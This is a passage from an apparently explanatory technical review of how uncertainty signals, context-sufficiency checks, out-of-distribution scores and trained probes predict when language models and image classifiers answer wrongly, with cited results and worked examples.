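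Some of the fall in uncertainty may come from shorter answers, which leave less room for variation. Only the prompt with a document included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens. This can't explain the difference between relevant and irrelevant documents, since both used the same instruction. Llama 2's disagreement score on PopQA was 0.52 without a document, 0.32 with an irrelevant one and 0.05 with a relevant one.

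The fifth constraint also helps explain why an irrelevant document cut Mistral's average disagreement on PopQA so sharply. On questions where Mistral kept the same answer, disagreement rose slightly, from 0.09 to 0.14, a difference that could be due to chance. The large fall must therefore have come from questions where the document changed the answer. Mistral became more consistent in its new answers, though they were no more accurate overall.

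Soudani and colleagues then corrected the signals by multiplying each uncertainty score by a factor. In their best version, a fact-checking model called MiniCheck rates from 0 to 1 how well the document supports an answer, and the factor is

$$1.20-0.05\,(\text{answers match})-0.05\,(\text{support for old answer})-0.90\,(\text{support for new answer})$$

If the answer stays the same and the document fully supports it, the factor is 0.20. If the answer stays the same without any support, the factor is 1.15, so the corrected uncertainty is almost six times as high. For Llama 2, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. For Mistral, the AUROC rose by only 0.04 on Natural Questions and 0.02 on PopQA, and fell by 0.01 on TriviaQA.

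The researchers chose the weights partly to maximise AUROC, so these gains don't prove that the five constraints matter in themselves. But nearly all the weight went to support for the new answer, which suggests that the original signals lacked this information.

### Sufficient context

Measuring support separately from the model's behaviour requires a definition of support that doesn't depend on the model's answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the context (the supplied text) as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is what country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

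A system can apply this definition to live questions because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But a text with a false answer also counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition to 115 difficult examples, and its judgments agreed with human labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the text agreed with them 81% of the time.

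They then tested models on three sets of questions. Many of the supplied texts were insufficient, including 55% of those in MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires models to combine several facts. The leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases where the text was insufficient.

Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that the models already knew many of the answers. Some answers were right for other reasons, such as a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question. In other cases, the text and the model's memory each supplied part of the answer. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to remember the rest. This example doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cases, because neither source was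 enough alone.

Larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the documents contained enough information to answer the question, but when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often made mistakes or abstained even when the information was there. Adding documents made the larger models abstain less. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents answered some of the questions.

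A quiz app that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues avoided this by combining sufficiency with the model's confidence. The legal tool should decline when the text is insufficient, even if the model's answer happens to be correct.

### Newer models

Newer models still don't reliably separate their own knowledge from what a document says. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified the answer a model consistently gave to a question, then showed it a passage and told it to ignore the passage and choose among four options from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible case for a different answer, and 33.7% when that case was plausible.

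A model that changed its answer broke the instruction but did not necessarily say anything false, so these are not error rates in the usual sense. Each question had at least two acceptable answers, and the plausible passages came from existing datasets that support one of them. Still, the result shows that telling a model to rely on memory doesn't guarantee that its confidence reflects memory. GPT-5.2 also followed the opposite instruction imperfectly. When Sun and colleagues told it to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its beliefs.

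The amount of text can also matter. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes questions about people and things that don't appear in the supplied documents. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10.2% of these questions with shorter inputs and 78.6% with longer ones. But Qwen3-Next 80B's rate fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000, then rose to 15.2% at 200,000. Frontier models did better than open-weight ones in *SAGE-QA*, but a team should still test its signal on inputs as long as the ones it will use, because results on short passages may not hold for longer ones.

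### Misleading documents

If a document is false, both confidence and support can be high while the answer is wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) asked Qwen2.5 7B who is president of the United States. Without any context it answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when its training data was collected. When they added a false claim to the prompt that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model gave that name instead, with higher raw scores for its first tokens.

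For a larger test, they took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. They sampled 15 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using no passage, the original passage or the misleading one. With the original passage, most or all of the 15 answers were often right. With the misleading passage, the share of right answers was often close to zero, even on questions the model had mostly answered correctly without a passage.

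They also found that uncertainty stayed low when a misleading passage turned right answers into wrong ones. They measured it from the *K* highest raw scores, or logits, that the model assigns to possible next tokens. If $a_k$ is the *k*-th highest logit, the measure is

$$\text{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

In this measure, higher logits count as more evidence and therefore less uncertainty. Two logits of 20 and 18 give an uncertainty of 0.050, while 40 and 38 give 0.025. But a model turns logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, so both pairs give the same probabilities. The measure can therefore fall even when the model's confidence in its answer hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the measure over the most confident tokens in each response, and most responses contain at least a few confident tokens.

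The repeated wrong answers are stronger evidence, because a signal based on sampling can't detect a planted mistake that appears in all 15 samples. Zhou and colleagues got better results with a probe on the model's hidden states, using token uncertainty to select which tokens to probe.

A check for sufficient context doesn't help here either, because a false passage can contain a definite answer. One remedy is to ask the question again without documents and compare the two answers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests five methods on small models. Three use only one pass over the passages, while the other two also ask the question without them. Each question comes with supportive, degraded, missing or misleading passages, and the misleading version replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one in a single passage. As the title indicates, prompting the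 model to abstain was not enough.

A difference between the two answers shows a conflict but not which answer is right. The document's answer is the better choice when a user asks for this week's price and the model learned last year's in training, but the answer from training is better if someone has tampered with the document. If the model never learned the answer, comparing the two can't distinguish a true document from a false one.

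### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

A model can also rely too little on what it knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 factual questions, mostly about famous people and places. The model could reply "Not enough information". Each condition had 147 runs because questions were repeated.

| What the model received | Instruction | Correct | Abstained |
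|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | Use your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved passages | Use only the passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| True but off-topic passages | Use only the passages | 0% | 100% |

With off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Even with ordinary retrieval, it failed to answer some questions that it could answer without passages. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without passages, but when the retrieved passages didn't contain the fact, it replied that it didn't have enough information.

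The last row is a perfect result for the legal tool, which should abstain when the passages are off-topic, but a serious failure for a quiz app. In either case, abstention doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge, because the instruction changed along with the passages. Soudani and colleagues, by contrast, allowed their models to use either the document or memory. A team that compared abstention rates between these two setups would partly be comparing their prompts.

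Llama followed instructions here, while GPT-5.2 had trouble following instructions about which source to use. But the tasks were very different, and Fasolino's sample is small. It is probably easier to notice that a passage is off-topic than to ignore one that argues for a plausible alternative.

### Checking the evidence directly

Confidence is an indirect measure of support, so some researchers train a separate model to judge the evidence. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built a verifier that reads a question, a proposed answer and the retrieved passages. It labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence, and the system answers only when the label is "supported".

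The verifier first scores each passage separately for whether it supports or refutes the answer. A simple classifier then combines these scores with measures of how much the passages conflict and how uncertain the retrieval was. This second step matters when an answer depends on several facts. If one passage identifies a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither passage alone shows where the film's director was born.

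Qiu and colleagues built a test from 900 questions of this kind. They paired each question with evidence that was complete, partial, related but insufficient, or irrelevant, or they changed the answer so that the evidence refuted it. The verifier's F1, averaged over the three labels, was 0.90, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge and 0.65 for averaging the passages' scores.

If researchers create insufficient evidence for a test like this by removing passages, the remaining text may be shorter or share fewer words with the answer. A classifier could then score well using only those differences. Qiu and colleagues checked for this with deliberately crude classifiers. On an earlier test they made from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a classifier that counted only shared words scored 41% higher than their verifier, and one that used only length scored 21% higher. They therefore treated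 that test as a warning and didn't rely on its results.

On the main test, the word-counting classifier reached an F1 of 0.61, about two-thirds of the verifier's score. The verifier also used retrieval scores that the researchers had assigned while building the dataset. Without them, its F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.84, so part of its success depended on information that a real system might not have.

There is also good evidence that the verifier responds to the passages. When Qiu and colleagues kept the question and answer the same but replaced complete evidence with incomplete evidence, the probability of "supported" fell in every case. It fell even when the replacement passages were about the same topic, some of which shared many words with the originals, so word overlap probably isn't the whole explanation.

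But the verifier did badly on HaluBench, a collection of answers labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a text. Its F1 for finding bad answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues conclude that checking sufficiency and detecting made-up content are distinct problems. They may be right, but the answers in HaluBench are also longer and come from other subjects, and the labels mean something slightly different, so the verifier may equally have learned patterns specific to its training set. Testing sufficiency on ordinary questions from a real retrieval system would help distinguish these explanations.

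Another approach is to train the answering model itself. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, gave a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters each question with four levels of evidence: unrelated text, part of the evidence, just enough evidence, and enough evidence plus extra text. They compared how likely the model was to begin the answer with how likely it was to abstain:

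$$s=\log P(\text{answer}\mid \text{question, text})-\log P(\text{abstain}\mid \text{question, text})$$

Training pushed *s* below zero for the first two levels and above zero for the last two. The model switched from abstaining to answering at exactly the right level for 80.7% of the questions, compared with 78.1% for an existing method of teaching models to abstain. A model trained only on examples with enough evidence never abstained but had the highest score on ordinary questions, so a team that tested only answerable questions would have picked the worst model for deciding when to abstain.

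The trained model gave unsupported answers to 9.5% of a separate set of unanswerable questions, compared with 10.1% for the existing method. This difference is small. The questions also came from the same three benchmarks as the training data, so they are not a demanding test of transfer. The model sometimes became less willing to answer when it received more passages than it needed.

The signal's main weakness was with text that mentions the right people or things but lacks the fact that connects them to the answer. An article about the 2014 World Cup has the same problem when a user asks who won in 2010.

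## Checking the signal on unfamiliar inputs

A model can be right about an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data, and wrong about a familiar one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. The table adapts that example.

| | The classifier is right | The classifier is wrong |
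|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | A clear photo of a bear | A photo of a bear half hidden by a tree, which it calls an ape |
| **Unfamiliar image** | An ape of a species missing from the training data, which it calls an ape | A house number, which it has to call an ape or a bear |

A system that abstains on unfamiliar images would decline to label the new ape species and give the wrong answer for the half-hidden bear. Researchers call the search for unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection, and the search for wrong answers error detection. According to Jaeger and colleagues, in most work on out-of-distribution detection, researchers say their goal is error detection but test only whether a score can be used to identify images from outside the training data.

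Much of the evidence comes from older experiments with image classifiers. Researchers know what data these classifiers were trained on, so they can tell which images are unfamiliar.

### A distance score and a confidence score

The Mahalanobis score is a common measure of unfamiliarity. It uses a classifier's features, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes a score for each class. One first finds the average features $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each class *c*, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A new input with features **h** then gets its squared distance from the nearest class average:

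$$d^2(\mathbf h)=\min_c\,(\mathbf h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a gap count for less in a direction in which the training examples vary a lot.

Softmax confidence is the classifier's version of answer confidence. It converts the class scores $z_c$ into probabilities and takes the largest:

$$\max_c\;\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a cat-dog classifier has two features. Cats average (−2, 0) and dogs average (2, 0), and within each class, the features are independent and each has a variance of 1. Only the first feature separates cats from dogs, so the ideal classifier ignores the second.

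| Input | Features | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (2, 0) | 99.97% | 0 |
| Animal halfway between cat and dog | (0, 0) | 50% | 4 |
| Airplane with one dog-like feature | (2, 5) | 99.97% | 25 |
| Airplane with two dog-like features | (2, 0) | 99.97% | 0 |

Softmax confidence flags the animal that could be either, while the Mahalanobis score mainly flags the first airplane. Neither can detect the second airplane, because its features are the same as a typical dog's.

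### Why a classifier may not notice a new class

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures have no simple fix. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that shares a few of the features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it never had to learn what makes airplanes different. Softmax confidence measures how clearly one known label beats the others, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are, but neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

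In one test, researchers trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs. The researchers also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes. When they set confidence-score thresholds to accept 95% of familiar images, the thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

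Low confidence can also make familiar images look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photos show several objects and so fit several labels, which lowers the model's confidence. The AUROC for telling these photos from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues report a similar failure with text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, but with confidence thresholds set in the same way, it also accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. However, SNLI has the same three labels and similar pairs of sentences, so the model may have judged many of those examples correctly. If so, its high confidence was a failure to detect out-of-distribution inputs but not a failure to detect errors.

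Modelling the density of the training data may seem more principled, but a wrong density model can do better than a perfect one. In an example from the paper, familiar inputs are numbers with a mean of 0, and unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar data far to the left flags the largest numbers and gets 0.92. The ideal score would be the ratio

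$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}$$

but the training data provides information only about the denominator.

Adding a class for "anything else" requires training examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will later receive. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

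Larger models do better, but progress is slow. To estimate a ceiling, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. With the largest model, even this classifier had an AUROC below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so the ceiling isn't strict.

Some bad results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

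### Nineteen methods on thirteen tasks

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tests whether methods that detect unfamiliar images also help with abstention. It compares 19 uncertainty methods on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten classes. One method was too unstable to run on ImageNet.

To test out-of-distribution detection, the researchers mixed clean ImageNet photos with an equal number corrupted by distortions such as blur, at the second of five severity levels. The Mahalanobis score separated the two groups best, but it was also the only method the researchers had tuned on corruptions of exactly this severity. At level three, two kinds of ensemble (which average the predictions of several models or output layers) overtook it, and at levels four and five it did worse than an ordinary classifier's confidence. Another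 method based on feature density came last at level two, with an AUROC of 0.675. The tuning therefore seems to have mattered more than the general idea of measuring distance.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested abstention on clean, familiar images by measuring selective accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. The Mahalanobis score did clearly worse than the other methods and could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Every other method scored above 0.91, and few beat the ordinary classifier.

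The uncertainty score looked better at detecting errors when the test mixed clean and corrupted images, because classifiers make more mistakes on corrupted ones. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 clean images right and 40 of 100 corrupted ones. A score that perfectly separates clean from corrupted images, but contains no other information, would have an AUROC of 0.71 for finding errors in the mixture and 0.5, or chance, within either group. A team that tests only the mixture could easily and mistakenly conclude that the score finds errors among ordinary inputs.

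Results for error detection and abstention also differed. Two "evidential" methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they made the classifier less accurate, so they lost this advantage when the researchers measured abstention by selective accuracy.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

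Epistemic uncertainty should be high on unfamiliar inputs, and aleatoric uncertainty on ambiguous ones. A common formula tries to separate the two by comparing several predictions *p* for the same image, such as those of an ensemble:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here *H* is entropy, and a bar means an average over the predictions. If two models each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic.

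In practice, the two estimates ranked images in much the same order. Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between them on ImageNet for all 12 methods to which the formula applies. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training examples of ambiguous images, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. A team that used the "epistemic" estimate to detect unfamiliar images would therefore also flag many familiar but ambiguous ones.

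The Mahalanobis score, by contrast, was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image. Its correlation with the ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as a strength, since the two scores could form a pair that actually measures different things.

### Confidence can still rank errors

The same benchmark has encouraging results for confidence scores. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level of corruption, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones stayed almost constant. This was true of every method except the Mahalanobis score. (A threshold set on clean images could still accept too many wrong answers.)

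On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by a similar amount, but AUROC also fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's wide variety of images may explain the difference. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks, and only the ImageNet one started from a pretrained model.

The methods also ranked differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so doing well on CIFAR-10 was weak evidence that a method would do well on ImageNet. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.5 or lower on nine of the 13 tasks. It was 0.53 for abstention, 0.37 for detecting corrupted images and only 0.08 for predicting disagreement among annotators.

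### Calibration under corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured calibration on images with 16 types of corruption at five levels each. The methods they tested included temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a single number chosen on held-out familiar data, and dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

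The table shows expected calibration error (lower is better) across the corrupted datasets. A quarter of these datasets had errors at or above the "upper quartile".

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
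| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruptions, but its error rose sharply as the corruption got worse. Ensembles held up best, and five models gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. On advertising-click data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than no adjustment did.

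Mucsányi and colleagues found that calibration on ImageNet was robust at the mildest level of corruption. This is consistent with Ovadia and colleagues, who also found low errors at that level.

Confidence scores could be badly misleading when the correct class was missing from training. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of answers with at least 90% confidence were correct. The problem was milder for text, where a model trained on ten newsgroup topics was usually more uncertain about ten other topics, and more uncertain still about sentences from a different source.

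### When unfamiliar inputs are also errors

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on several kinds of unfamiliar image. For each score, they measured the error rate among answered questions, averaged over all thresholds. The table shows their results for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The lower error in each row is in bold.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis score |
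|---|---|---|
| Familiar | **1.4%** | 2.1% |
| New subclasses of known classes | **7.0%** | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | **6.9%** | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | **21.9%** |
| New classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | **22.2%** |
| New classes, house numbers | **45.6%** | 47.0% |

Across the six datasets, softmax confidence had the lower error in all 12 tests without new classes, while the Mahalanobis score had the lower error in eight of the 11 tests with new classes. The second result makes sense because any answer about a new class is wrong, so detecting an unfamiliar image also detects an error. But a new species of ape still has a correct label, so the Mahalanobis score may reject good answers about it.

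Rounding can make softmax confidence look worse at finding errors than it is. Computers often round probabilities very close to 1 up to exactly 1, which creates ties. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers.

### What "unfamiliar" means for a language model

The developers of many large language models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check whether an input resembles it. The data is also so vast that most topics probably appear in it, although many exact phrases don't.

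In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched 1.3 trillion tokens of the RedPajama models' public training data for short sequences from three sets of questions. In NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences never occurred in the training data. Many were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". A system that treated every unseen phrase as unfamiliar would flag a large share of normal questions.

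The frequency of a question's phrases predicted errors only weakly on factual questions, with an AUROC of about 0.6, and had no measurable relation to errors when the model answered from a passage. The average log-probability of the answer predicted errors better on all three datasets.

Combining frequency with answer confidence helped a little on two datasets and apparently much more on NQ-Open, where one error classifier's accuracy rose from 59% to 73%. But some of that gain had little to do with unfamiliar questions. One rule in the classifier flagged 57 bad outputs, and in the examples Zhang and colleagues show, the model had repeated the label that introduces each question in the prompt. A simple check for empty answers would have caught these.

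Counting names in the training corpus may be a better way to detect missing knowledge than counting phrases. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that uses statistics from the corpus to decide when to retrieve documents. On questions about people and things with at most ten mentions in the corpus, it got 10 to 17 percentage points more answers right than the model without retrieval. Two systems that used the model's internal uncertainty to decide when to retrieve gained almost nothing on these questions. They were competitive on names with 11 to 1,000 mentions but did worse again on more common ones, perhaps because the model was confident in wrong answers. Counting names, however, requires access to the corpus or a good substitute.

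Another option is to measure distance from a smaller set of examples. *AP-OOD* (2026) does this for text summarisation and detected texts from four other sources with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. This shows that the method can recognise a different kind of text, but not that the model would summarise it badly.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Mahalanobis score to predict whether answers are good. The usual version averages a model's activations over a whole text, and it mostly failed, as Vashurin and colleagues had also found. Measuring each token separately and comparing it only with tokens from good answers worked better. On two datasets, leaving bad answers out of the comparison raised the prediction-rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3.

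Their most complete version also learned how to weight the distances from different layers, and included the probability of the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had a ratio of 0.82 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 0.41 for the answer's probability alone. On TriviaQA the difference was tiny, at 0.70 and 0.69. (The advantage often shrank or disappeared when the training examples came from other datasets.)

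By this point the score measures how much an answer resembles earlier good answers, and no longer how far an input is from the training data. That makes it closer to a probe for correctness, so its success doesn't show that unfamiliar questions cause errors.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar caution. The paper treats the choice of each next token as a classification problem and adapts out-of-distribution methods to it. It reports strong accuracy at detecting made-up content in reasoning tasks, using a single answer and no extra training. This is good evidence that the methods can help detect errors in language models. But even a method originally designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can detect errors without detecting such inputs.

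A team with an undisclosed model can still check whether new questions differ from its validation questions. If it applies an uncertainty score validated on trivia to a legal search tool, it should label each question by source and each answer by correctness, then measure error detection on the legal questions alone. If the score's AUROC is good on a mixture of trivia and legal questions but close to 0.5 on the legal questions alone, the score is mostly separating legal questions from trivia.

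## Checking whether a trained signal carries over to a new task

Suppose the team with the trivia score instead trains a probe on a few thousand of the model's trivia answers, each labelled right or wrong. Disagreement between samples is calculated the same way on every task, but a probe uses whatever features predicted right answers in its training data. Some of those features may predict wrong answers on legal questions.

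### How a good probe can fail on a new task

In a simplified example, the probe reads only two features. One is higher when the model recognises the subject of the question, and the other is higher when the answer is short. On trivia, the two features average (1, 1) for right answers and (−1, −1) for wrong ones. On legal questions, short answers tend to be wrong, so right answers average (1, −1) and wrong ones (−1, 1). Within each group, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1.

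A linear probe multiplies the features by weights **w** and adds the results. If $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average features of right and wrong answers, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf w\cdot(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})}{\sqrt2\,\lVert\mathbf w\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best probe for trivia gives both features the same positive weight, while the best one for legal questions gives answer length a negative weight.

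| Signal | AUROC on trivia | AUROC on legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition alone, untrained | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on legal questions | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The trivia probe does better than recognition alone on trivia because it also uses answer length, but relying on length makes it fail on legal questions. If length were twice as strong a clue on both tasks, the probe's AUROC on legal questions would be 0.03, and it would reject nearly all the right answers before the wrong ones.

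### Building a transfer matrix

With real tasks, the team can build a larger version of this table, called a transfer matrix. The team trains a probe on one dataset, then freezes it, including the layer it reads and the scaling of its features. They measure AUROC on held-out questions from that dataset and from all the others, and repeat the process with each dataset as the source. Some targets should be similar to the source, such as a second set of trivia questions if the source is trivia, and others should be different tasks.

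Comparing the frozen probe with an untrained signal, such as the probability of the answer, shows whether the probe is worth using at all. Comparing it with a small probe trained on labels from the target shows how much better a probe could do there. If this local probe works well and the frozen one doesn't, the hidden states still contain useful information, but the frozen probe doesn't extract it correctly. If both do badly, training on another source is unlikely to help, and the team should check its labels or try other features.

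Each cell needs enough test questions. With 200 answers, 60 of them wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07. The team should also look at individual cells, because an average can hide a target where the probe ranks answers backwards.

### Nineteen sets of features on seven datasets

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on seven datasets in three formats. TriviaQA, PopQA and SciQ ask for short written answers, BoolQ and StrategyQA ask yes-or-no questions, and ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple choice. Pairing each training dataset with each test dataset gives 49 combinations. Seven use the same dataset for both, ten use different datasets with the same format, and 32 use datasets with different formats.

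They compared 19 sets of features, using linear probes by default. Each probe had between 800 and 1,000 labelled answers from its source. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the features.

| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Same format, new dataset | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token, last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
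| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Token entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The "same dataset" column averages five models, while the other two are for Qwen3 8B alone, so small differences between them mean little.

The lookback ratio measures how much each attention head attends to the prompt rather than to the answer generated so far. It transferred very well to new datasets in the same format but performed close to chance in new formats. A team that tested it only on other short-answer questions would have wrongly concluded that it was robust. The prompts may explain the drop, since BoolQ adds a passage and the multiple-choice questions add a list of options, which changes what the model can attend to.

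Internal variance consists of only three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and token entropy. A probe with three inputs can't learn much about a question's format or topic, which may be why it transferred so well. With Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention features also lost much of their advantage in new formats, but the ranking of the features changed substantially, so internal variance may not do as well with other models.

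A probe trained on a single number, such as token entropy, learns little more than whether high values are good or bad. If it learns the wrong direction, an AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.30. When Srey and colleagues trained probes on single measures of how the layers differ, probes from different sources sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.42 for token entropy suggest the same problem. An untrained entropy score avoids it because a person decides in advance that high entropy means less trust.

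Larger probes helped weak features on the source dataset but added little to strong ones. Srey and colleagues say that larger probes generally transferred worse, but in their appendix they say only that larger probes did not consistently transfer better.

A team may not need transfer if it can label some answers from the target task. With Qwen3 8B, AUROC improved quickly up to about 128 to 256 labelled answers and only modestly after that. But if the model is right 93% of the time, 256 answers contain only about 18 mistakes, so a team with an accurate model may need to label many more.

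The prompt should also stay the same. On multiple-choice questions, probes generally did worse when the model had to write one sentence of reasoning before its answer, even though its answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning partly reversed the drop.

### From short answers to longer texts

Srey and colleagues then trained probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from all seven datasets and tested them on longer texts. The models wrote these texts on 500 subjects, including people, artworks and cities. A separate model split the texts into single factual claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies.

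| Signal, Qwen3 8B | Training | AUROC on those biographies | AUROC on eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 256 biography claims | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Last hidden state | Seven short-answer datasets | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Internal variance | 256 biography claims | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Internal variance | Seven short-answer datasets | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.72 | 0.67 |

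The local probe on hidden states was clearly the best signal on the biographies it was trained on, but on the other sets it did worse than token entropy, which needs no training. Raising the number of labels from 64 to 256 increased the probe's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78 on the biographies, but only from 0.58 to 0.62 on the other sets.

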